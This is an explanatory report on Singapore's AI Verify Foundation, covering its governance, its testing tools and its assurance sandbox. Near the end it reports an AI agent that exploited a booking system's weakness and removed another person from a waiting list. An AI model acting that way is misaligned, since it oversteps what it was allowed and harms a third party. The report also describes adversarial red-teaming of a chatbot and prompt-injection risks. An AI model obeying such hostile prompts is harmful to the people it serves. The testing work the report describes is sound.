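# The AI Verify Foundation: Singapore's open-source AI assurance community

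## Joining the Foundation: ownership, voting and members

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company in Singapore that develops open-source tools for testing artificial intelligence and brings together organisations that build, use and test AI systems. Its owner is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates the country's technology and media industries. Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the Foundation on 7 June 2023. Organisations can join as premier or general members, but only premier members have a seat and a vote on its Governing Committee.

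The Foundation works in AI assurance, which means producing evidence, through tests or checks, that lets others judge whether an AI system behaves as claimed. A bank that buys software to screen loan applicants cannot tell from a sales brochure whether the software treats men and women alike. Somebody has to run it on suitable cases, count the errors and record the method so that a customer or regulator can follow what was done. The developer can do this itself, but its customers may reasonably prefer that someone else does. IMDA shares that preference, and its 2023/24 annual report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, describes third-party testing as a source of "external validation and added trust".

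### From government pilot to open-source foundation

In May 2022, before it had a foundation, IMDA released AI Verify, a framework of principles and checks with a software toolkit. It released this as a "minimum viable product", a deliberately basic version meant to draw feedback. More than 50 companies took an interest, including Dell, Hitachi, IBM and UBS, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, a copy of the launch release. IMDA said it did not carry on alone because methods for testing AI were still immature, and improving them would take expertise from across industry and research. At the launch, the minister, Teo, also said that government could not do it alone and that the private sector had expertise to offer, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).

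ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022, between the pilot and the launch, widened the gap. AI Verify's technical tests worked on conventional models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, mostly from tables and images. The toolkit could not test generative AI, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. So from its first day, the Foundation had the job of extending the toolkit to generative AI.

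There was also a regulatory reason. On the day of the launch, IMDA published a discussion paper with Aicadium, an AI company owned by Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. According to the summary in the release copied by Microsoft, they argued that technical tools and standards have to be ready before regulation can work, and that most were still under development. Singapore had no plans for a general AI law at the time. Without a law requiring it, companies test their AI only if they choose to, and those that helped write the tests are probably more likely to run them.

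IMDA could have put the code online without a foundation, but creating one gave companies something to join. AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* sets out a three-part mission: to foster a community that contributes to testing frameworks, code, standards and best practices; to create a "neutral platform" for collaborating and sharing ideas on testing and governing AI; and to build a network of advocates who spread AI testing through education, outreach and marketing.

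The Foundation's legal entity is AI Verify Foundation Ltd. Scam.SG's *AI Verify Foundation Ltd*, a profile that draws on company-register data, lists it as a public company limited by guarantee, registered on 31 May 2023, a week before the launch. A company of this type normally has members instead of shareholders. They promise to pay a set sum towards its debts if it closes, and they have powers similar to shareholders', such as voting on its constitution. The Foundation calls itself a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, which in a company without shares presumably means that IMDA is its only member in law.

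### What an organisation joins

According to a footnote to the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, premier and general members are not "constitutional members" and have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to members of a company limited by guarantee. Both are contractual partners, but only premier members have a seat on a committee.

To join, an organisation picks one of two tiers and signs a membership agreement that sets out its benefits and duties. Neither the agreements nor any membership fees are public. The charter does not specify who admits or refuses applicants. The Governing Committee only gives "guidance" on membership, which seems to leave the decision with the company. The charter also does not require applicants to show that they have tested their own AI, so membership alone is not evidence that a member's products are safe or fair.

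The charter overrides a membership agreement wherever the two conflict, and only the premier members' representatives can vote to change the charter. On that wording, a committee on which general members have no vote could change their membership terms.

Companies can download and run the Foundation's tests without joining or contacting it. All code contributed to or released by the Foundation is under the Apache License 2.0, a permissive open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided they keep the required notices. Contributors sign a Developer Certificate of Origin to state that they have the right to submit their work, and the contribution process binds non-members and their employers to the same licence. Technical documentation for the AI Verify toolkit is free to reuse with attribution. Members own whatever they build with the open-source code. The reasons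 to join are contacts, publicity, an early view of IMDA's plans and, for premier members, a say in what the Foundation does.

### How much of a say

The Governing Committee consists of one representative from each premier member, a Chair elected by those representatives, and any further representatives the Chair appoints. Observers, guests, staff and the Chair's appointees may attend but not vote.

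The committee's powers are mostly advisory. Under the AI Verify Foundation's charter, it provides guidance on strategy, membership and product development, and promotes the Foundation's visibility. The strongest wording is "setting the direction" of the product roadmap. The committee also votes on matters in these areas that are brought to it, though the charter does not specify who can bring them. The charter does not give it control of the budget, the staff or the appointment of an executive director, and does not oblige the company's directors to follow its advice. The fact sheet issued at the launch went further, stating that premier members "will set strategic directions", but the charter is the better guide for a company considering the premier tier.

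Other open-source foundations sell members more power than the AI Verify Foundation does. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project for software used by AI agents, has priced its top membership tier at $350,000. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, this buys a company a guaranteed seat on the governing board, with influence over the budget and the approval of new technical projects.

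The charter also provides for a Technical Committee. The Governing Committee is to form it "at an appropriate time" and will decide its membership and duties. Until then, the charter sets up no separate body in which engineers, as opposed to company representatives, decide what counts as a good test.

Meetings are confidential unless the Governing Committee waives the rule, though it may also hold open community meetings. The committee aims for consensus, and when that fails, each premier member's representative has one vote. The table shows how the charter's rules apply to the seven premier members of 2023 and the nine of November 2026, assuming that everyone present votes.

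| Decision | Rule | With seven premier members | With nine premier members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum | At least two-thirds of premier members' representatives | 5 present | 6 present |
| Vote at a meeting with a bare quorum | Majority | 3 votes | 4 votes |
| Vote at a meeting with full attendance | Majority | 4 votes | 5 votes |
| Electronic vote without a meeting | Majority of all Governing Committee representatives | At least 4 votes | At least 5 votes |
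| Change to the charter | Two-thirds of all premier members' representatives | 5 votes | 6 votes |

Four of the nine premier members can thus carry a decision if only six attend. Any four can also stop a charter amendment, or block every decision at a meeting by staying away. The figure for electronic votes is a minimum because the rule refers to all "Governing Committee representatives", which could include the Chair's appointees. These appointees have no votes, but if they count towards the total, every two raise the number of votes needed by one.

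If a vote ties and the committee cannot resolve it, the Chair has a casting vote. This matters most at a bare quorum, where the vote can split three to three.

The committee advises a company that IMDA owns, so if IMDA lost a vote, the result would only be guidance to its own subsidiary. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, has one of the committee's nine votes, the same as Dell or Salesforce, and six companies could rewrite the committee's charter over its objection.

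### Who has joined

The seven founding premier members were Aicadium, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. The launch release gives the number of general members as more than 50 in the version Microsoft published and more than 60 in the one from PR Newswire. *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA* (Chia, 2023), a Straits Times report from the following day, put the whole Foundation at at least 60 industry players.

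IMDA later settled on a figure of 60 corporate members at the launch in June 2023. Its annual report for 2023/24, published no earlier than September 2024, gives "over 140" by then. The next report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future* for 2024/25, says membership tripled to 200 "in the last year". That conflicts with the earlier report, since a rise from 140 to 200 is a little over 40 per cent. IMDA probably measured from the launch, because growth from 60 to 200 is more than a tripling. Two hundred is the latest official count that can be tied to a year.

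The premier tier has changed with less publicity. As of November 2026, AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine premier members: AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. An older, undated version of the same page lists the original seven. AWS joined before the Foundation and IMDA issued their generative AI framework in May 2024, because Amazon's *AWS launches responsible generative AI community in Singapore* reports an IMDA official welcoming AWS as a premier member when that framework was still "soon to be launched". No public dates exist for when Dell and Resaro joined.

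Aicadium is no longer on the list but is still a member of the Foundation. AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* now includes the statement Aicadium supplied in 2023, nearly word for word, with "premier member" changed to "member". Neither Aicadium nor the Foundation has publicly explained the move.

The general members are far more varied. They include banks and insurers such as DBS and AIA, Singapore Airlines, Changi General Hospital, the state research agency A*STAR, consultancies, trade associations and many firms that sell AI testing or governance software. Some have said what they want from membership. Amdocs, a software supplier to banks, planned to build the AI Verify toolkit into its own services. BGA, an advisory firm, described the Foundation as a chance for companies to shape how AI technologies, testing and regulation "are co-developed". IBM, a premier member,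 had a similar commercial interest at the launch. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, IBM's Singapore head wrote that the company supported the framework in its own AI governance platform.

### How neutral is the platform?

A "neutral platform" could be neutral between competing companies, between the companies that sell AI and the people who have to live with it, or between industry and the state. The Foundation does best on competing companies. Google, Microsoft and AWS have one vote each, none of them can buy a second, and the code is as free to their rivals as to them. (IBM is a partial exception. It has owned Red Hat since 2019, so one corporate group has two of the nine votes.)

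Voting power is less evenly balanced between sellers and users. Seven of the nine premier members are large technology vendors, enough to form a quorum, win any vote and amend the charter on their own. No bank, hospital, university or consumer group has a vote. Resaro is the only specialist tester with a vote, and it was also among the firms interested in the Foundation's accreditation scheme for testers in May 2026. Competing testers such as Advai and Asenion are general members without a vote. The charter has no rule on conflicts of interest. None of this shows that vendors have skewed a test in their favour, and the committee's limited powers would make that harder, but its meetings are confidential, so outsiders have little means of checking.

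The Foundation has hardly any independence from the state, and its choice of leaders has brought it closer to IMDA over time. Shameek Kundu, an early executive director, came from outside government. *Shameek Kundu* (2025), a speaker biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), lists a job at the Californian AI-testing start-up TruEra and, before that, one as group chief data officer of Standard Chartered Bank. Even so, the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, listed Kundu under "Government" in *Shameek Kundu*, a profile on its AI policy site. CDO Magazine reported Kundu's departure in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* (2025). Shapefin, under the same headline, reported that Kundu started at the Foundation in August 2024 and at the bank on 23 September 2025.

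AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* shows that Lee Wan Sie was executive director by May 2026. Lee also holds government posts as IMDA's cluster director for AI governance and safety and as head of policy at Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OECD's *Wan Sie Lee*. Lee therefore helps write the country's AI policy while running the foundation, which is supposed to offer neutral ground for discussing it.

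The chair also comes from IMDA. The Singapore International Cyber Week *Speaker* page for Ong Chen Hui describes Ong as an assistant chief executive of IMDA and "Chair of AI Verify Foundation", and credits Ong with developing the AI Verify toolkit. It is unclear whether Ong chairs the company's board or the Governing Committee. If it is the committee, an IMDA official also holds the casting vote.

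There is a decent case for this structure. Testing standards need the knowledge of the companies that make AI, but a body owned by those companies would struggle to convince anyone that its tests were hard to pass. Because the state owns the Foundation, no vendor or group of vendors can take it over, however the committee votes. State ownership also gives the Foundation's work a direct route into policy, which presumably helps attract members. The open licence is a further safeguard, because anyone who thinks IMDA or the vendors have spoiled the tools can copy the code and carry on independently.

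The weak point in that case is that IMDA has a stake in the results. Its mission is to drive Singapore's digital transformation, and it wants companies to adopt AI. According to IMDA's 2023/24 annual report, three of the premier members, AWS, Google and Microsoft, are also its partners in a programme that helps local businesses build generative AI applications. The agency and these vendors share a stronger interest in tests that reassure buyers than in tests that many products fail. Publishing the Governing Committee's votes would help outsiders see which interest its decisions favoured, and the charter already allows the committee to waive confidentiality whenever it likes.

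## Using the Foundation's guidance and testing tools

The Foundation's main guidance is the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which it issued with IMDA in May 2024. Its two main software packages are AI Verify, which tests conventional models, and Project Moonshot, which tests applications built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Using the guidance and the software is voluntary.

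### How the generative AI framework came about

The framework grew out of a discussion paper that IMDA and Aicadium published the day the Foundation launched. They described six risks of generative AI: convincing mistakes, leaks of private data, large-scale disinformation and cyberattacks, copyright disputes, inherited bias, and the difficulty of specifying what people want a system to do. They also proposed six areas for action, including third-party testing.

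AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (October 2023) sorts existing tests into five categories: general capabilities, capabilities in fields such as law and medicine, safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks, and undesirable uses. It also recommends a baseline of tests for every LLM before release. To choose the baseline, it starts from AI Verify's 11 principles and keeps the seven that concern model development. It then drops explainability, because nobody can yet see clearly why an LLM gives a particular answer, and reproducibility, because a creative-writing tool's output should vary. It also drops human oversight and security, which concern the organisation more than the model. It turns the remaining three principles, robustness, fairness and data governance, into five things to test: robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and the leaking of training data.

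The catalogue names specific tests for each of the five but warns that this does not endorse their reliability. To test for leaked training data, for example, a tester needs to know what a model was trained on. Developers rarely disclose this, so the test relies on the assumption that most models have seen a well-known collection of emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The list is also dated, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 as its examples. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* still presents the catalogue as a draft.

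IMDA and the Foundation launched the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox to try such tests in practice. According to Baker McKenzie's *AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launch first-of-its-kind Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox*, each case was meant to bring together a model developer, an application developer, an outside tester and regulators. IMDA expected the cases to expose gaps in areas such as human resources, security and Singapore's cultures and languages. IMDA's *List of Participants in Sandbox* has 16 names, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, the Singaporean bank OCBC and Resaro.

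The Foundation and IMDA released a draft of the framework on 16 January 2024, and IMDA took comments until 15 March, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024). The final text came out on 30 May, after more than 60 organisations had sent feedback, including OpenAI, Meta, the US Department of Commerce and the Motion Picture Association. It has nine "dimensions", up from six areas in the discussion paper. Incident reporting and security were new, and content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from) had previously been part of accountability.

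The Foundation's contribution is hard to separate from IMDA's. The disclaimer in *Generative AI*, the Foundation's copy of the discussion paper, names only IMDA and Aicadium as the paper's producers. A footnote in the final framework adds the Foundation as a co-publisher, but the disclaimer is more believable because the Foundation was launched only on the day the paper came out. The catalogue refers to the discussion paper as earlier work by the same authors and calls the baseline "our policy position", which sounds more like a government agency than a non-profit. IMDA and the Foundation jointly published the draft and final framework, and they share the copyright on the final text.

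The two bodies also shared people. When Moonshot was launched in May 2024, the American software company DataRobot (2024) quoted IMDA's Ong Chen Hui as chair of the Foundation's Governing Committee, so an IMDA official was chairing the committee when the framework came out. Most likely, IMDA led on policy while the Foundation added its name and provided a network of companies to consult. IMDA issued the next framework, on AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence), in January 2026. The Foundation lists it in its library and notes that an update in May 2026 added case studies.

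### The nine dimensions

The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) addresses governments and researchers as well as companies, so a deployer cannot act on all of it.

| Dimension | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Share out responsibility by who controls what, and give users redress |
| Data | Use good data, and clarify how privacy and copyright law apply to training |
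| Trusted development and deployment | Follow common safety practices and disclose them, as on a food label |
| Incident reporting | Set up ways to report and fix faults, and notify others of serious incidents |
| Testing and assurance | Use outside testers and develop common testing standards |
| Security | Protect models against new kinds of attack as well as familiar ones |
| Content provenance | Label AI-generated content so that people can tell where it came from |
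| Safety and alignment research | Cooperate across borders on keeping AI in line with human intentions |
| AI for public good | Widen access, improve public services, train workers and limit environmental costs |

The dimension on testing and assurance follows the model of finance and healthcare, where outside checks are routine. Its two parts cover how to test and who should do it.

Under the framework, outside testers would begin with the benchmarks developers use. Industry would then agree on common benchmarks and methods, helped by shared software, and standards bodies such as ISO would turn the more mature methods into formal standards. The framework suggests testing at least robustness and fairness, and possibly reproducibility, although the catalogue had rejected reproducibility as a universal test for LLMs seven months earlier.

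The framework calls for a larger pool of qualified outside testing firms and, eventually, a way to accredit them for independence and competence. The Foundation has since created such a scheme, AI TAP. But the framework does not define independence. It has no rule on whether a tester may sell other services to the company it tests, or on who should pay for the testing.

Starting with the developers' own benchmarks also limits what an outsider can add. The outsider can make sure the test is run properly and reported honestly, but a benchmark that misses a fault when the developer runs it will probably miss it when the outsider does. The framework acknowledges that benchmarking and red teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment.

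### Running AI Verify

The choice of tool depends mainly on what the system produces. AI Verify is for models that sort cases or predict a number from tables or images, while Moonshot is for applications that use an LLM to answer questions.

AI Verify consists of a framework and a toolkit. The framework is a set of process checks, or questions about how an organisation manages its AI, grouped under 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the wellbeing of society and the environment. The toolkit adds technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness.

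IMDA extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *News*. The toolkit's technical tests still work on tables and images, not chatbots, and companies with LLM applications answer the process checks in a separate web application.

The bank from the previous section wants to know whether its loan-screening software treats men and women alike. Under the AI Verify Foundation's instructions for version 2.0 of the toolkit, it would supply a dataset, such as past applicants whose outcomes it knows, and the model, either as a file or through a connection to a running system. The bank's data scientists would then run the tests. A fairness test can compare the model's error rates for men and women, and an explainability test can show which inputs, such as income, most influenced its decisions. The toolkit also includes tests from Veritas, a project for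 financial firms, that help a bank see the trade-offs of moving its approval cut-off. Robustness tests for image models corrupt the pictures to check whether the model still gets them right.

Meanwhile, compliance staff fill in the process checklist. The bank uploads the test results to the toolkit's web portal, which combines them with the checklist in a report. The bank can use a standard template or design its own.

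### Running Project Moonshot

Moonshot comes in two versions. The older one, which was still labelled beta in early 2026, has a web interface and suits someone who wants to try a few tests. The newer one is built to run automatically whenever a company updates its application.

A benchmark run in the older version begins with a "connector", code that links Moonshot to the application. For models from well-known providers, the user needs only an access key. The user then picks a "cookbook", which contains one or more "recipes". According to the AI Verify Foundation's documentation, a recipe combines a set of questions, templates for putting them to the model and a measure for scoring the answers. The Foundation gives the example of a true-or-false question on whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. (It is a Malay dish, so the answer is false.) Moonshot sends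 each question to the application and scores the replies.

Paragraph-length answers are much harder to score than true-or-false ones. Another LLM can mark them, and the catalogue cites research that found this 22 times cheaper and 129 times faster than using people. The catalogue also warns that LLM markers can favour long answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. Users should therefore check some of the marking by hand.

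The AI Verify Foundation's *Quick Start Guide* explains that, for red teaming, the user opens a session, selects the applications to attack, chooses an attack method and sends prompts. Some attack methods generate hostile prompts automatically. Moonshot saves the whole exchange.

The older version produces the raw results and a web report with charts. The newer one runs any combination of tests with a single command and saves a results file, which a company can turn into a summary report. IMDA's *moonshot cicd*, the guide to the newer version, says that version's first tests are for question-and-answer applications. They cover four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and hostile prompts. The Foundation's FAQ lists a fifth, bias in decision-making, so a company worried about bias should check that its version includes that test.

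Neither tool's report is a certificate. The company chooses which version to test, which data to use and which tests to run, and it can do all this without the Foundation knowing. The process checks rest on the company's own answers. A report also doesn't cover untested risks or later versions of the application. It is useful evidence if it gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the work.

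### Reading a failure rate

Even a well-run test can leave the main question open. Suppose a company has decided to accept a failure rate of no more than 5%. It sends 200 prompts to its chatbot, and 10 of the answers are unacceptable. The failure rate in the test is 5%, but the company may be wrong to call this a pass.

But another 200 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts, and the Foundation recommends using one when interpreting results. A common choice for failure rates is the 95% Wilson interval:

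(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate (0.05), n is the number of prompts (200) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The result is 0.0585 ± 0.0311, or about 2.7% to 9.0%. The chatbot's true failure rate could plausibly be well under the company's limit or nearly double it.

| Illustrative result | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval | Compared with a 5% limit |
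|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% | Below |
| 10 failures in 200 | 5.0% | 2.7% to 9.0% | Unclear |
| 20 failures in 200 | 10.0% | 6.6% to 14.9% | Above |
| 70 failures in 2,000 | 3.5% | 2.8% to 4.4% | Below |

If the company wants the whole interval to be under 5%, the system can fail at most three of 200 prompts (1.5%) or 80 of 2,000 (4%). More testing therefore makes it easier to show that a reasonably good system's failure rate is under 5%, though no amount will give a conclusive result for a system whose true rate is exactly 5%.

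For the interval to be valid, the prompts must also resemble a random sample of what users will ask, and the scoring must be correct. If the test contains only polite questions in English, the interval does not apply to rude questions in Tamil.

### Who uses the tools?

There is little public evidence of Moonshot's use. AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023), an index entry for the older version's code on the software-sharing site GitHub, shows 308 stars (bookmarks), 59 copies made by other users and two open issues in February 2026. The code had changed that month, so somebody was still maintaining it. These numbers are modest for a tool intended for global use, but they do not include companies that run it privately, and the newer version has a separate repository.

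There is better evidence of outside help. DataRobot, the Singaporean hospital group Thomson Medical and the telecoms company Singtel all worked on Moonshot before its launch. The AI company H2O.ai agreed to contribute benchmarks and code, and to support the Foundation's recommended tests on its own platform, according to *H2O.ai Collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation*. That could spread the tests to customers who never download Moonshot, though the agreement alone doesn't show that H2O.ai has contributed anything.

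The Foundation also invites companies to share their experience through a six-question form, including what they tested, why they chose AI Verify, what difficulties they had, what they learned and whether they would recommend it. It does not ask for test results. The answers can help other companies plan their own testing, but they are closer to testimonials than to evidence that the tools find faults or make products safer.

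### Should testing stay voluntary?

One objection to voluntary self-testing is that companies can choose which results to publish. Suppose a chatbot has a true failure rate of 7%. On a single run of 200 prompts, it has about a one-in-six chance of failing on 5% or less of them. If the company runs five fresh sets of 200 prompts and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to about 60%. The company can do this without falsifying anything, and a reader who sees one good report cannot tell how many bad ones preceded it.

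Singapore did not make tests compulsory, and IMDA and Aicadium gave reasons for this in the discussion paper. They argued that governments needed more expertise before they could enforce such rules, and that existing laws on data protection and particular industries might already cover part of the problem. They also worried that strict rules on open-source models would discourage collaboration. In 2023 this was a strong case against writing particular tests into law, because each developer was using its own benchmarks and companies would have been forced to pass tests that the catalogue did not vouch for.

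This argument is weaker against compulsory disclosure, because a government does not need to know the best test for bias to require a company that advertises one result to publish the others. The framework takes a step toward disclosure by proposing "food labels" with information for buyers about a model's training data, evaluation results, safety measures and known risks. But it leaves industry to agree on the contents, possibly with help from governments or third parties, and the labels are voluntary.

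The framework leaves room for mandatory testing later. It suggests that a standard approach could include "a baseline set of required safety tests", and that governments could set risk thresholds above which models face extra oversight. Until Singapore does either, pressure to test has to come from customers. A bank buying a chatbot can write the tests, the number of prompts and the pass mark into the contract before anyone runs the tests, and insist on seeing every result.

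## Having an application tested and choosing a tester

A company that has tested its own chatbot can hire an outside firm to test it again. The Foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox introduces companies to testers, and since October 2026 its AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) has recognised some testers as competent for a stated scope. Both grew out of a 2025 trial, the Global AI Assurance Pilot.

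### The Pilot

IMDA and the Foundation launched the Pilot in February 2025 to learn how companies could test generative AI applications in real use. Most work on AI testing had focused on the underlying models. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the Foundation's report on the Pilot, argues in its introduction that testing the models is not enough. An application connects a model to a company's own data and software, which can also fail. How much error is tolerable also depends on the job, since a made-up answer matters more in a hospital than on a staff helpdesk.

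The Pilot had five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one LLM or multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text).
- It had to be live or intended to go live, so proofs of concept did not qualify.
- The exercise had to consist of technical testing, not a check of the company's procedures.
- The tester had to test the application and not just the model underneath.
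- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

The last rule stopped companies from marking their own work. As worded, it did not exclude a tester that sold the deployer other services.

Between March and May 2025, 17 deployers worked with 16 testers. They came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered 10 industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve applications were for internal users and five were for external ones. Twelve of the 17 kept a person involved in the process. The Pilot therefore produced more experience with supervised tools for staff than with unsupervised public chatbots.

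Deciding what to test took considerable effort. According to the AI Verify Foundation's summary, deployers were most interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and content safety. IMDA's release on PR Newswire recommended involving subject experts throughout because the risks varied with industry, language and culture.

Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check content safety in applications for external users. A public benchmark has no questions about one bank's products or one hospital's treatment guidelines. Most testers used data made for the application they were testing, and many added red teaming or simulated conversations. Starting with the developers' own benchmarks, as the generative AI framework advises, would therefore have been a poor choice for most of the Pilot's applications.

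Testers mostly used human reviewers and LLMs acting as judges to mark the answers. The Pilot's report concludes that LLM judges are necessary because human reviewers alone cannot handle large tests. It also concludes that people must design these judges carefully and check them against human decisions, and that simpler and cheaper methods sometimes work.

### Testing Changi Airport's chatbot

AskMax is a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport at Singapore's Changi Airport. It first filters out unsuitable questions, then looks up relevant airport information, which an LLM uses to write a reply. A last step checks the reply before the traveller sees it.

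The airport's operator, Changi Airport Group, was concerned about users' safety, public trust and its own reputation. These concerns were too vague to test, so the Pilot broke them down into specific kinds of bad answers and gave the testing to two firms. The AI Verify Foundation's case report, *AskMax*, describes what each firm did.

Paris-based PRISM Eval tried to make AskMax produce harmful content. Its software wrote hostile prompts and refined them based on the chatbot's replies. It sent about 27,000 prompts in six categories: disinformation, manipulation, hate, illegal activities, exploitation and violence. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (full compliance with detailed harmful information), and PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a failure.

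Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, looked for problems in more ordinary conversations. It tested for hallucination, toxic speech and over-refusal (declining to answer a question although the chatbot has the information). The firm generated about 100 conversations on each topic, based on the airport's own material, and ran them on a copy of the system. It used a separate automated judge for each problem. The hallucination judge split each reply into claims and checked whether the airport's information supported each one. Guardrails AI adjusted the judges over three or four rounds to match what the airport wanted, and its staff then checked a sample of the judges' decisions from every topic.

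This method can catch a chatbot that invents a bus route, but probably not one that repeats an outdated route from the airport's own files, because the judge treats those files as correct.

The case report calls the samples of about 100 conversations statistically robust. Samples of that size can reveal common faults but are too small to show that a fault is rare. If AskMax had hallucinated in five of 100 conversations on a topic, the 95% Wilson interval for the hallucination rate would run from about 2% to 11%. Even with no hallucinations in 100, the upper end would be 3.7%.

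The PRISM Eval tests took about 50 hours each from the airport team and the tester. The chatbot's developer also needed about a week to build the connection. PRISM Eval upgraded its platform halfway through and the earlier scripts stopped working, so part of the work had to be redone.

The report does not give the results. It says that the airport had identified the right risks and that the testers changed their priorities midway after seeing recurring patterns, but it does not describe the patterns. PRISM Eval measured the average number of steps needed to get a bad answer. No accepted standard exists for how many is enough, so the airport judged the figure by its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with LLMs on its leaderboard, though these lack AskMax's filters and airport information. The programme was meant to move testing from models to applications, but it had to rely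 partly on a model-testing tool, because PRISM Eval's tool was designed largely for LLMs, not complete chatbots.

### What the case reports cannot show

The AskMax scores are missing by design. The Sandbox, which took over from the Pilot, asks participants to publish their methods, tools and difficulties but not their results. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that an outside firm tested its application without revealing how well it did.

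The participants were also volunteers. Companies that expect bad results have less reason to apply, so even a full set of scores would not show how often generative AI applications fail in general. The reports also do not include a count of serious faults that outside testers found and the deployers had missed, which would be the best evidence that hiring a tester is worth the money.

There is a good reason for confidentiality: fewer companies would volunteer if they had to publish their failures. But the Foundation could still publish totals without naming companies. It could ask every deployer and tester pair how many serious faults the tester found, how many were new to the deployer and how many the deployer fixed.

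### Joining the Sandbox

The Sandbox opened on 7 July 2025 and is still running. A deployer or tester applies by email, and the Foundation tries to find it a partner. The tester then runs the tests in its own computing environment or the deployer's. An engagement lasts up to three months, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. It ends with a published case study or report.

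The Sandbox's entry rules resemble the Pilot's, but the test must also add something new to what IMDA and the Foundation know. In July 2025, a test could do this by covering an AI agent, a new industry or a risk such as inappropriate data disclosure. The Sandbox is for generative AI, with a possible exception for older systems that process images or video, so the loan-screening software from the earlier sections would not qualify, though the same bank's chatbot might.

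IMDA and the Foundation charge nothing for introductions or guidance, but testers may charge for their work, especially if they have already done one free test in the Pilot or Sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a guide for applicants, says the two bodies were "working towards" paying part of the fee, with testing in Singapore as one condition. The Foundation's FAQ still used the same words in November 2026, so it is safer for a deployer to budget for the full fee until it has a subsidy in writing.

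Other Singapore regulators may take part, at least as observers, but a participant can refuse this. IMDA and the Foundation do not see the test results unless the deployer or tester asks to share them. The sandbox does not relax any rules during the trial, as sandboxes in finance often do, and it offers no certificate or promise that a regulator will accept the application later.

By May 2026 the Sandbox had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total includes the Pilot. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts from February 2025, and the Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases for 2025 and 13 for 2026, so the Sandbox itself added 13 in about ten months.

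The new cases are few but varied. They include a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance, a voicebot that medical students use to practise talking to patients, and a Thai bank group's internal chatbot that has to understand Thai, English and mixtures of the two. Three deployers from the Pilot (Changi General Hospital, NCS and Fourtitude) came back with another project and a different tester, presumably because they found the first round useful.

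### From case studies to Starter Kits

In January 2026 IMDA published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, general guidance that draws on the Pilot, comments from more than 60 companies, and advice from government technology and cybersecurity experts. The guidelines are voluntary and have three steps: identify the relevant risks and set a pass mark for each, run the tests, and assess the results.

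| Risk | What a tester checks in the application's answers |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Whether it is right about its own subject and responds suitably to questions outside it |
| Bias in decision-making | Whether outcomes differ between groups, or change when only a detail such as gender changes |
| Undesirable content | What harmful content it produces, how often and how easily |
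| Data leakage | What sensitive information it reveals, how often and how easily |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Whether it resists instructions meant to override its safeguards, including ones hidden in material it reads |

The Starter Kit follows the Pilot report's advice to test the inside of an application as well as its answers. It pairs "output testing" with "component testing" of parts such as filters and document search. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a component test can show whether it found the wrong document or misread the right one. The kit also covers over-refusal, which Guardrails AI looked for in AskMax. A chatbot could avoid leaking data by refusing every request, so testers should check that it remains helpful.

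The Starter Kit recommends public benchmarks for some common situations but none for bias or data leakage, because these depend too much on the application. Several of the benchmarks for Singapore and South-East Asia were still in development when the kit was published. The kit also rejects a universal pass mark. Each organisation has to set its own, which is sensible because a medical tool and a shopping assistant need different levels of accuracy. But two applications can then both "meet" the baseline with very different failure rates, so a buyer needs to see the threshold as well as the result.

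AI agents need a different kind of test because they take actions as well as answer questions. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a case in which a user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place could have recorded a success.

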